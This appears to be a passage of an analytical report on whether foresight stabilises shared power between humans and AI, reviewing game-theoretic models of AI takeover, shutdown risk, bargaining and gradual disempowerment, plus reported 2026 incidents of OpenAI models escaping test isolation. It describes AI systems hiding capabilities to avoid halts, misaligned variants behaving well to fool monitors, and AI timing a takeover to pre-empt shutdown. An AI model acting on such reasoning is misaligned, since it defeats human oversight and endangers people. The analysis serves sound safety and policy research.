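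The argument gives a reason to lower one's estimate of the risk of disaster, but it doesn't show that people always respond. People saw the Second World War coming and saw fisheries decline, yet they prevented neither. The millennium bug was an unusually easy case. Everyone knew the exact deadline, each company gained by repairing its own computers whatever others did, and programmers remained just as able to act as the date approached. A fishery is much harder to save. Nobody knows the smallest population from which the fish can recover, each fleet gains by catching more while others hold back, and by the time the stock has visibly collapsed it may be too late.

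Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could take power from people in a way that is harder still to stop. They ask whether humans would notice and coordinate, and answer "Not necessarily". Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote, buy and protest, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work.
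2. Companies that replace people with cheaper and faster AI systems outcompete those that do not, so income and decisions move away from people.
3. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens than one that lives on taxes from their wages.
4. People might use the state or public opinion to protect their economic position. But companies that gain from AI can spend their growing wealth on influencing both.
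5. Success there brings the companies more wealth, and people have less power for the next attempt.

The trend might also be hard to see. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version in which the economy booms and people grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks. Foresight can even speed up the process. If companies and students expect AI to take over a kind of work, they stop investing in the human skills for it, which makes the takeover easier.

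Equations like Richardson's can show why the links between the three systems matter. Let x be the share of human influence lost in each system, and suppose it is the same in all three. People win influence back at a rate of 1, while each other system's loss adds to x at a rate of 0.6. With two systems, x changes at a rate of (0.6 − 1)x = −0.4x, so the loss shrinks. With three, the rate is (0.6 + 0.6 − 1)x = 0.2x, so the loss grows. Someone who studied the economy and the state, then the state and culture, would conclude each time that people recover their influence. The numbers are invented, and Kulveit and colleagues give no such equations.

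The disagreement is largely about how a changes as people lose influence. If alarm makes them push back harder, so that a = 1 + 0.5x, the loss stops at x = 0.4 and they keep substantial power. If their ability to push back shrinks faster than their alarm grows, so that a = 1 − 0.5x, the loss accelerates until they have little power left.

Critics of Kulveit and colleagues can fairly point out that people start with the votes, nearly all the property and the command of every army, and that a slow loss of power gives them years to use these. AI systems that do what their users ask could also help voters spot the trend, check what companies tell them and organise. Kulveit and colleagues think that making individual systems obedient is not enough, because an obedient system will also help a company lobby or a government shape opinion. That seems right, but it doesn't show whether these uses would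 have a larger effect than the help to voters.

To strengthen their case, Kulveit and colleagues would need to show that correction gets weaker as AI spreads, for example that a law protecting human work failed because companies had used their gains from automation to undermine it. A lasting fall in labour's share of American national income, which has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, would establish the economic part of the trend but not the loss of political power. Their critics would need cases in which people reversed a slow loss while it was reducing their ability to respond. The millennium bug does not qualify, and neither does the extension of the vote, because the elites acted while they still had plenty of power.

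### Missing cases

Judging foresight only by famous disasters makes it look useless, because historians rarely record the disasters that people prevented. Judging it by warnings that came to nothing has the opposite effect, because some of the predicted disasters were never going to happen and can be mistaken for ones that people prevented.

Suppose experts issue 100 warnings of disaster, of which 40 are mistaken. People prevent 45 of the 60 real disasters and the other 15 occur, so the true rate of prevention is 75 per cent. A historian who studies only the 15 disasters will find a neglected warning before each one and conclude that people never act. An optimist who counts every warning not followed by a disaster as a success will put the rate at 85 per cent, because that count includes the 40 mistaken warnings. If people had prevented only 5 of the 60 disasters, the same method would give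 45 per cent, although the true rate would be about 8 per cent.

A fairer test would collect expert warnings before anyone knows the result, then compare places that acted with similar places that did not. For the millennium bug, that means comparing organisations that repaired their software with those that left it alone. No such comparison is possible for a permanent loss of human control, since it has never happened and any people studying it afterwards would no longer be in control.

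Records of AI incidents have gaps too. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that got around restrictions on an Australian health statistics portal in June. The authorities did not learn of it until September. Incidents that no monitor caught are missing from the records, and a system that hid its abilities would leave even less evidence.

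### What laboratories and governments did in 2026

There were many public warnings about AI in 2026, and several responses to them. A response changes the dynamics if it shifts power directly, changes the rule by which power shifts, or gives others a reason to act differently, but a promise may do none of these.

In July, one of OpenAI's research models broke out of an isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its upcoming models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. Its new monitoring would use about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Days earlier, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards were good enough for it to carry on, according to The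 Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic may have been right, but a company that slows down while its closest rival continues takes the loss alone, as did the students who bought expensive chips.

On 20 September, another OpenAI model found a gap in the filter that kept it offline and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but TechSpot reports that the automatic shutdown failed. OpenAI therefore knew about the problem, but the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

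OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. In November, it described its new safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without internet access, and a central control can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds, even if the researcher's program has no stop function. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that OpenAI added two independent layers of blocking after the September incident.

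The 11-day pause by itself was only a delay, because a system that stops and then resumes under the same rule reaches the same end state 11 days later. The shutdown control is a real change, because it outlasts the pause and gives people a means to act that they lacked in September. However, it covers only OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI decides when to use it. It also does not address the commercial pressure to hand decisions to AI systems that are working as intended.

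OpenAI has yet to carry out some of its other plans. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, says that structured safety documents should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it calls full safety cases, which are rigorous, evidence-based arguments about risk, an "aspirational north star". OpenAI has also promised to advocate international methods for deciding when development should slow or stop.

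The American government's main response was an accord that President Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the government's AI task force agreed that each company would set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that control standards and board reviews are due in January.

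Deadlines make a broken promise easier to spot, but a company that misses one faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. In the chip experiments, people kept non-binding pledges when doing so was in their own interest and mostly broke them when it was not. The auditors could change those interests if they publish their findings, or if customers, insurers and lawmakers act on them. The auditors could also give everyone a better idea of how close a dangerous threshold is. An auditor who reports only to the company's board would do much less. The first real test will be whether a company stops a profitable project because of an audit.

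Barrett and Dannenberg suggest how a treaty can do better when fear of the threshold is not enough. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted members' trade with non-members in the chemicals it controlled. Once enough countries had joined, the others lost more by staying out than by joining, so the treaty no longer had to rely on goodwill, whereas the White House accord still does.

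## Apply the checks to power shared by humans and AI

Some economists, AI executives and legal scholars hope that people and AI will keep sharing power because, if each side needs the other, each would lose more by leaving than by staying. Countries stayed in the Montreal Protocol for much the same reason. Mohseni tests this hope with several linked models, some in which the actors follow fixed rules and some in which they look ahead. Together, the models help show whether foresight makes shared power more or less stable.

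### What humans can supply or threaten

Humans have two kinds of leverage over AI in Mohseni's model. They supply things it needs, such as labour and chips, and they can harm it if the two sides fail to agree. Suppose for now that AI is a single party that cares only about its own output. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that AI could produce without humans, and let m be the share of all resources that humans need to live as well as they did before AI.

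1. Without humans, AI would have all the resources but produce only θ of its full output.
2. If it leaves humans a share x and they cooperate, it produces 1 − x of its full output.
3. AI therefore gains from cooperating only if x is below 1 − θ.
4. Humans are better off than before AI only if x is above m. A deal that achieves both is possible only if

m < 1 − θ

If AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands, m is 1/3 and exchange can work until θ reaches 0.67. If it makes them ten times as productive, m is 0.1 and the limit is 0.9. AI's capability cancels out of the condition, so even a very powerful AI can be a good partner while it still needs people. (The human share must also be large enough to sustain human work, but that is a weaker requirement in these examples.)

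Let c be the loss that humans could inflict on AI if talks failed, as a fraction of AI's full output. The condition then becomes m < 1 − θ + c. Suppose m is 1/3, θ is 0.8, and humans could destroy 20 units of output. If AI can produce 100 units, c is 0.2 and the right side is 0.4, which exceeds m, so a good deal is possible. If AI's capacity grows to 1,000 units, the same threat makes c only 0.02. The right side falls to 0.22, and a good deal is no longer possible.

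Humans may not get a good deal even when one is possible. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, and without a deal humans might lose land and energy to an AI that could outbid them. In Mohseni's main illustration, AI's bargaining power grows with its independence. Humans fall below their pre-AI level when θ is only 0.34, although a better deal remains possible until 0.67.

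### A tipping point without foresight

Another of Mohseni's models describes a population of AI variants that never make choices. Aligned variants leave a share of their resources to humans, while misaligned variants leave nothing. Each type grows in proportion to what it keeps, so misaligned variants spread unless someone punishes them.

Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources, for an expected sanction of σq. The monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, so detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread. If z is the misaligned share of the population, the law of motion is

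dz/dt = z(1 − z)[x − σq(1 − z)]

and the tipping point is 1 − x/(σq). With x = 0.2 and σq = 0.5, it is 0.6. Misaligned variants die out if they start below that share and take over if they start above it.

Suppose z is already 0.65. Raising the expected sanction to 0.8 moves the tipping point to 0.75, so misaligned variants start to decline. But if developers wait 10.4 units of time, z passes 0.75 and the same measure fails. After 13.7 units z passes 0.8, and then no sanction can work, because the expected sanction can go no higher once monitors catch every offender and take everything it has. Developers who foresee the tipping point can therefore keep the mixed state stable if they act soon enough. They could also remove the tipping point by using monitors from outside the population, as Mohseni recommends. Detection would then stay constant, and an expected sanction of 0.5 would always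 outweigh the 0.2 that misaligned variants gain.

Foresight among the variants would have the opposite effect. Suppose misaligned variants could choose to behave well for a while. A variant that misbehaves alone keeps 0.5 of its resources on average, while one that behaves keeps 0.8. But if 65 per cent of all variants misbehave at once, each offender keeps 0.825. Misaligned variants therefore have a reason to behave until enough of them expect the others to misbehave, and until then the monitors would find nothing wrong.

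### Halting and hiding

Humans can look ahead in Mohseni's two-period model of the transition to independent AI. After the first period, they can halt development and keep the present terms. If they continue, AI becomes more capable and less dependent on them, and the two sides bargain again. Humans halt if they expect the new terms to be worse.

In one of Mohseni's examples, AI cares a fair amount about humans, and the first agreement gives humans a payoff of 0.95, up from 0.63 before AI. In the second period, resources are so productive that 30 per cent of them would give humans the same 0.95. AI could keep the other 70 per cent, and its output would be far higher than if development stopped. But if AI has become fully independent and has all the bargaining power, humans can expect only about 0.13. Humans foresee this and halt development, so both sides lose the gains they could have shared.

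A binding promise of slightly more than 30 per cent would prevent the halt. Without one, inefficient halts occur in 65 per cent of the second-period conditions Mohseni tries if AI cares nothing for humans, and in 86 per cent if it cares as much as in the example. Moderate care makes halting more common because it improves the terms humans would be giving up. The halts disappear only when AI is almost perfectly aligned. These percentages depend on which conditions Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

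To halt at the right time, humans need to know how capable AI is. If they would halt any AI they knew was highly capable, a capable AI gains by appearing weak. This holds whatever its goals, because even an aligned AI may want to continue its work.

Suppose a weak AI brings humans a benefit of 1, while a capable one brings a benefit of 2 if it is aligned and a loss of 10 if it is not. Half of capable AIs are misaligned, so humans lose 4 on average by continuing with one. If tests catch a fifth of the capable AIs that hide, hiding is worthwhile for an AI unless the loss from hiding exceeds 80 per cent of what it would gain from continuing. If a fifth of all AIs are capable and all of those hide, humans get 0.16 on average, compared with 0.8 if none hid.

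If only a tenth of capable AIs were misaligned, humans would gain 0.8 on average by continuing, and no AI would need to hide. A rule that halts AI for capability alone therefore undermines the tests it relies on. Mohseni recommends against such a rule and adds that hiding its abilities does not show that an AI is misaligned. Researchers have already got language models to deliberately underperform on capability tests.

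### Two games with different endings

Mohseni asks whether peace leaves humans better off than before AI. Other models are about whether there will be peace at all, including the one in Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). The AI in their model is misaligned and has roughly human ability. Under present law, its developer owns it and may shut it down or retrain it, backed by the courts and the police. In the table, "attack" means trying to disable the other side permanently, and the AI's payoff is listed first.

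| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000. Threatening AI with legal penalties does not help, because it already expects humans to destroy it. A right not to be deleted might help, but only if humans could give AI more than 1,000 of the 5,000 they get from a one-sided attack, to make obedience worthwhile, and still keep more than 3,000 themselves. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999, no split could meet both conditions.

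Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to attack would be useless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary deals, such as the exchange of computing power for a cancer cure, and an attacker would lose all future trade.

Whether that is enough depends on how long both sides expect trade to last. Suppose the 3,000 from peace arrives as 300 a year with δ = 0.9, and trade adds another 300 a year to each side. If trade lasts forever, peace is worth 6,000, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. Attacking is still the best response to an attack, so peace and war are both equilibria.

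Now suppose everyone knows that AI will stop needing human goods after 20 years. Both sides will attack once trade ends. Keeping the peace in year 20 is therefore worth only 1,500 (600 plus 0.9 × 1,000), so both attack that year instead. The same reasoning applies to year 19 and every earlier year, so war starts immediately. Actors who assumed that today's trade would last would have kept the peace for 20 years. An uncertain end is less dangerous, because if trade has a fixed chance of ending each year, and that chance is below about 2.8 per cent, peace can hold until trade ends.

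Salib and Goldstein expect trade to remain valuable for a long time, because humans may keep a comparative advantage in some work even if AI becomes better at everything. Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that humans add something, and what they add may be worth less than the resources they need.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models the fear of shutdown directly. A cooperating AI earns r per period but faces a probability p of permanent shutdown in each one. It can instead take over at a one-off cost C and earn r without further risk. Its gain from taking over is

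δr/(1 − δ) − C − r/(1 − δ(1 − p))

With r = 1, δ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, this is 99 − C − 50.25, so AI gains unless a takeover costs more than 48.75 periods' reward. With δ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the limit is 3.74. An AI with δ = 0.5 never gains, even if p is 0.5. Saklakov describes the resulting game in words, again shown here with AI's payoff first:

| | Humans trust AI | Humans shut it down first |
|---|---|---|
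| AI cooperates | high, high | zero, moderate |
| AI fights | value of takeover, very low | low, low |

If AI would lose by taking over, there is a peaceful equilibrium and a violent one, and the outcome depends on what each side expects. Saklakov argues that the peaceful equilibrium disappears once AI's gain from taking over rises to zero, because humans cannot trust an AI that has nothing to lose by fighting.

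In Salib and Goldstein's original game, both sides attack regardless of what they expect. In Saklakov's game, expectations can determine whether there is peace or war, and human fear makes war more likely. Raising the shutdown risk from 1 to 5 per cent increases the largest loss that AI would accept for a takeover from 48.75 to 82.2, while cutting the risk to 0.1 per cent lowers that limit to 8. Patience also works differently in the two games. A patient AI values future trade, which favours peace, but it also has more to lose from a shutdown.

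The assumption that every takeover succeeds makes Saklakov's AI too aggressive. With δ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, an attempt that led to shutdown if it failed would need a 51 per cent chance of success to be worthwhile, even if it had no other downside.

### Why the two sides might fail to agree

Both games assume that the two sides know each other's payoffs. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that war can also start because they disagree about who would win. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the disputed resources. AI thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so it expects war to yield it 0.48 of the original resources. Humans put AI's chance at 30 per cent, so they expect 0.56. These shares add up to 1.04, so no peaceful division can give both sides what they expect from war. With these losses, a deal becomes impossible when AI's estimate of its chance of winning is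 more than 25 percentage points above humans' estimate.

A gap that large is plausible because test scores do not translate into a chance of military victory, and humans and AI have no earlier wars to learn from. Goldstein adds that the two sides may analyse the same evidence differently, and that people who see AI only as a tool may overestimate their own chances. Better measurement would help, which makes Mohseni's result about hidden capability more worrying.

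Goldstein also applies Fearon and Powell's argument about shifting power between states to AI and humans. AI might improve in sudden jumps, especially if it helps to build its successors. Some compromises would also shift power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken AI in every later negotiation, and allowing AI to improve itself would weaken humans in the same way.

Even if war began, humans and AI might both prefer to limit it. Countries at war can tacitly agree to spare cities or stop at a river, because each recognises what the other would want to protect. AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so there would be fewer obvious limits for the two sides to settle on. Goldstein suggests capping increases in AI capability, designing AI to resemble humans more closely, and letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions.

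Barnett replies to arguments of this kind that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that this holds when humans care only about consumption and the AI's goals need limited resources, because the AI could then satisfy them while giving up little. But Mohseni adds that many people would also want the power to correct AI, and that an AI would have to care about them to some degree to accept that.

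How aligned AI needs to be depends heavily on whether its desire for resources has a limit. Mohseni measures alignment on a scale from 0, where AI cares only about its own output, to 1, where it cares only about humans. In the cases where AI is most independent and powerful, the typical alignment needed is 0.98 if the value it places on resources grows with its capability, but 0.51 if that value stays constant. The numbers depend on how Mohseni scales the two payoffs, but the difference supports Barnett's view of AI systems with limited goals.

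Barnett's reply is weakest for the period when AI no longer needs humans but humans can still shut it down. In Saklakov's model, AI takes over because it risks being shut down, even if it wants nothing that humans own. Independence makes peace safer only if the threat each side poses to the other also declines.

### Foresight among states

Governments may fear each other's AI more than AI itself. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether a state would go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most tasks. They judge the probability low in absolute terms, but conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. That is plausible, since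 a state that already has AGI might be able to attack at less risk to itself.

Leaders would fight over AGI only if they believed it would transform the balance of power. The newsletter Import AI points out that this creates a dilemma for their advisers, because warning leaders about powerful AI could make war more likely, but so could leaving them unprepared. Such a warning is a reflexive forecast, and withholding it may not work for long. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects China to be able to track technical progress inside American projects. It also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. The two governments may therefore foresee different shifts in power from the same systems.

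Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence also makes the race dangerous. If superintelligence would give the United States a decisive military advantage, a rival that wants to survive has a strong reason to stop the United States from building it. Avoiding the race would remove that reason. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could continue but convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it could.

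Promises about current intentions would not be enough, because rivals would have to believe that the United States would keep its word after gaining enormous power and that its future leaders would have the same intentions as its current ones. Patell and Guest therefore look for actions that only a restrained state would take.

A state cannot prove its good intentions by spending money. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to a restrained state, while an aggressive state would gain that 10 and another 50 from dominating its rivals afterwards. The aggressive state would pay any price that the restrained one would. Deposits that the United States would lose by breaking its promise are more useful, but they would have to be worth more than the 50 gained from domination.

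A stronger method is to build AI systems that cannot or will not help destroy another state. Rivals would have to verify that the known systems have this limit and that no secret systems exist. The limit would also have to carry over to every later system these systems help build and to the technologies they invent, and nobody can yet guarantee this.

But restraint need not be perfect to prevent war. Suppose a rival sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then use the advantage to destroy the rival. The combined risk is 10 per cent. If the rival would attack at 8 per cent or more, measures that halve the last estimate to 20 per cent would lower the combined risk to 5 per cent and prevent the attack. Patell and Guest make the general point that imperfect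 restraint can be enough, and aiming for that seems more realistic than looking for a single promise that everyone will believe.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the United States more resilient to AI-enabled threats, without trying to win or slow the race to AGI. A country that expects to survive a rival's lead has less reason to attack early.

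### The six checks on one mixed state

We can try the six questions from the first section on a mixed state that combines Mohseni's dependence with Saklakov's shutdown risk. Humans hold 40 per cent of all resources and AI holds 60 per cent. Without humans, AI could at first produce only 20 per cent of its full output, but this share rises by three percentage points a year. AI's discount factor is 0.99, and a takeover would always succeed. The table shows when AI would first gain by taking over, assuming its independence then stopped rising.

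| Yearly chance that humans shut down a cooperating AI | Takeover is free | Takeover costs ten years of full output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | year 4 | year 7 |
| 0.1% | year 12 | year 16 |

The forecast changes the outcome it predicts if humans react by becoming quicker to shut AI down. If the AI would lose nothing in a takeover, raising the chance of shutdown from 0.1 to 1 per cent brings the danger forward by eight years. The danger would come later if the forecast led humans to protect well-behaved AI systems from shutdown.

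Foresight can also remove the years of peace. Suppose the chance is 1 per cent and humans, having read the table, plan to shut AI down in year 3. If AI foresees this, it can expect about 1.8 years' full output by waiting, against 19.8 from taking over now without losses, so it attacks in year 0. If a takeover meant losing 20 years' output, AI would do better to wait, even though it expected the shutdown. The first attack may therefore come long before the date in the table, unless the losses from conflict are large enough.

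Any coalition to control AI has to be strong enough to carry out its threat. If a few governments demand a shutdown while the companies that profit from AI resist, the real risk of shutdown may give AI a motive to fight, and AI may have little reason to fear the result because the coalition is too weak to contain it.

Humans could promise to shut AI down only if it breaks agreed rules. This would lower the risk to a cooperating AI while preserving the penalty for a breach. AI would need a reason to believe the promise, such as a court or several independent key-holders who could block an unjustified shutdown. AI would also have to bind itself, because once it was fully independent, a takeover would be unattractive only if it meant losing 44 years' full output, even if the risk to a cooperating AI were just 0.1 per cent. Mohseni argues that such arrangements are most likely to work if humans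 set them up while they can still halt AI development. An AI may later enforce the bargain, in which case its own goals would matter.

Finally, both sides would need at least a rough idea of the dates in the table. Those dates depend on how much AI still needs people, which ordinary capability tests do not measure. Mohseni therefore recommends monitoring how much of AI's labour, chips and power supply still requires humans.

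Four conditions largely determine whether foresight helps:

| Condition | Foresight steadies the mixed state if | Foresight upsets it if |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the shift | AI can compensate humans as their position weakens | One new system could make AI independent almost at once |
| Visible capability | Both sides can measure it, and a high score alone does not trigger a halt | AI gains by hiding it, or the two sides disagree about who would win |
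| Credible promises | Each side binds itself while the other can still enforce the terms | The stronger side can later cancel them |
| Costly conflict | Fighting would cost each side more than it could gain | Humans can no longer impose a cost that matters to AI |

The conditions can work against one another. Humans might make conflict more damaging by keeping a large off-switch ready, but a visible plan to use it would give AI a reason to act early. Peace can also last after the arrangement stops being good for humans. If humans need a third of all resources to match their pre-AI lives, exchange alone can provide that share only until year 15. With a 0.1 per cent shutdown risk and a takeover that causes heavy losses, AI would still not gain by fighting then, but it could offer humans less than a third.

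### When AI sees further than humans

Unequal foresight may delay conflict without making humans safer. Suppose AI could take over now with a 60 per cent chance of success, or in ten years with a 95 per cent chance. Failure means shutdown, and the other numbers come from Saklakov's main example. Attacking now is worth 59.4 to AI, while cooperating for ten years and then attacking is worth 86.1. AI therefore waits, and humans who judge it by its behaviour see ten years of cooperation.

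If humans become alarmed and raise the yearly shutdown risk from 1 to 10 per cent, waiting is worth only 35.9 to the AI, so it attacks now. Late and partial human foresight can therefore be worse than none. Humans would need either enough control to stop the attack or a promise that makes waiting safe for both sides.

An AI with better foresight than humans might gain power without attacking. It could accept good terms today, knowing that humans will depend on it more each year, and renegotiate when they can no longer refuse. This resembles gradual disempowerment, except that one side foresees the outcome. The AI could also find weaknesses in a binding agreement that the humans who drafted it missed.

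Developers could reduce the imbalance by limiting how far ahead AI systems plan, since Saklakov's short-sighted AI never confronts humans. But the limit would make the systems less useful for long projects, so companies would have a commercial reason to remove it. Tools that help people forecast AI's growing independence could reduce the imbalance without this drawback, provided the forecasts do not come from the system whose power is in question.

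### Are "humanity" and "AI" single players?

Salib and Goldstein defend two-player models by noting that classic models of war treat each country as a single actor. They add that millions of copies of one AI system might share the same goals and coordinate well enough to count as one actor. Goldstein describes how different AI systems might also learn to act together, starting with strikes and shared funds. He also notes that a civil war would not require an AI government.

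The assumption is reasonable for identical copies that can communicate. It is less convincing for AI systems with different goals, because some of those systems might warn humans about the others. But competition between AI systems would not necessarily protect people. In Mohseni's model, rival AIs bid for human help until humans get the full value of what they contribute, but that value still falls to zero as AI becomes independent. Saklakov conjectures that one AI with a reason to seize power could draw all the others into conflict.

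Treating "humanity" as a single player is harder to defend. Salib and Goldstein themselves note that a developer gets most of the benefit from shutting down a misaligned AI, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. A company may also keep running a profitable system that most people would rather shut down.

Humans also differ in how much AI needs them. If several groups can supply the same input, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A group that controls something irreplaceable, such as advanced chips, does much better. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of people control what AI depends on, and they stay above their pre-AI level without any alignment until θ reaches 0.92. The other 95 per cent already need an alignment of 0.81 when θ is 0.5, mainly because Mohseni assumes they have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict.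 The population as a whole needs only 0.73 to stay above its pre-AI level on average. A model that treats humanity as one player would therefore show people as better off than before AI at an alignment of 0.75, even though 95 per cent of them were worse off.
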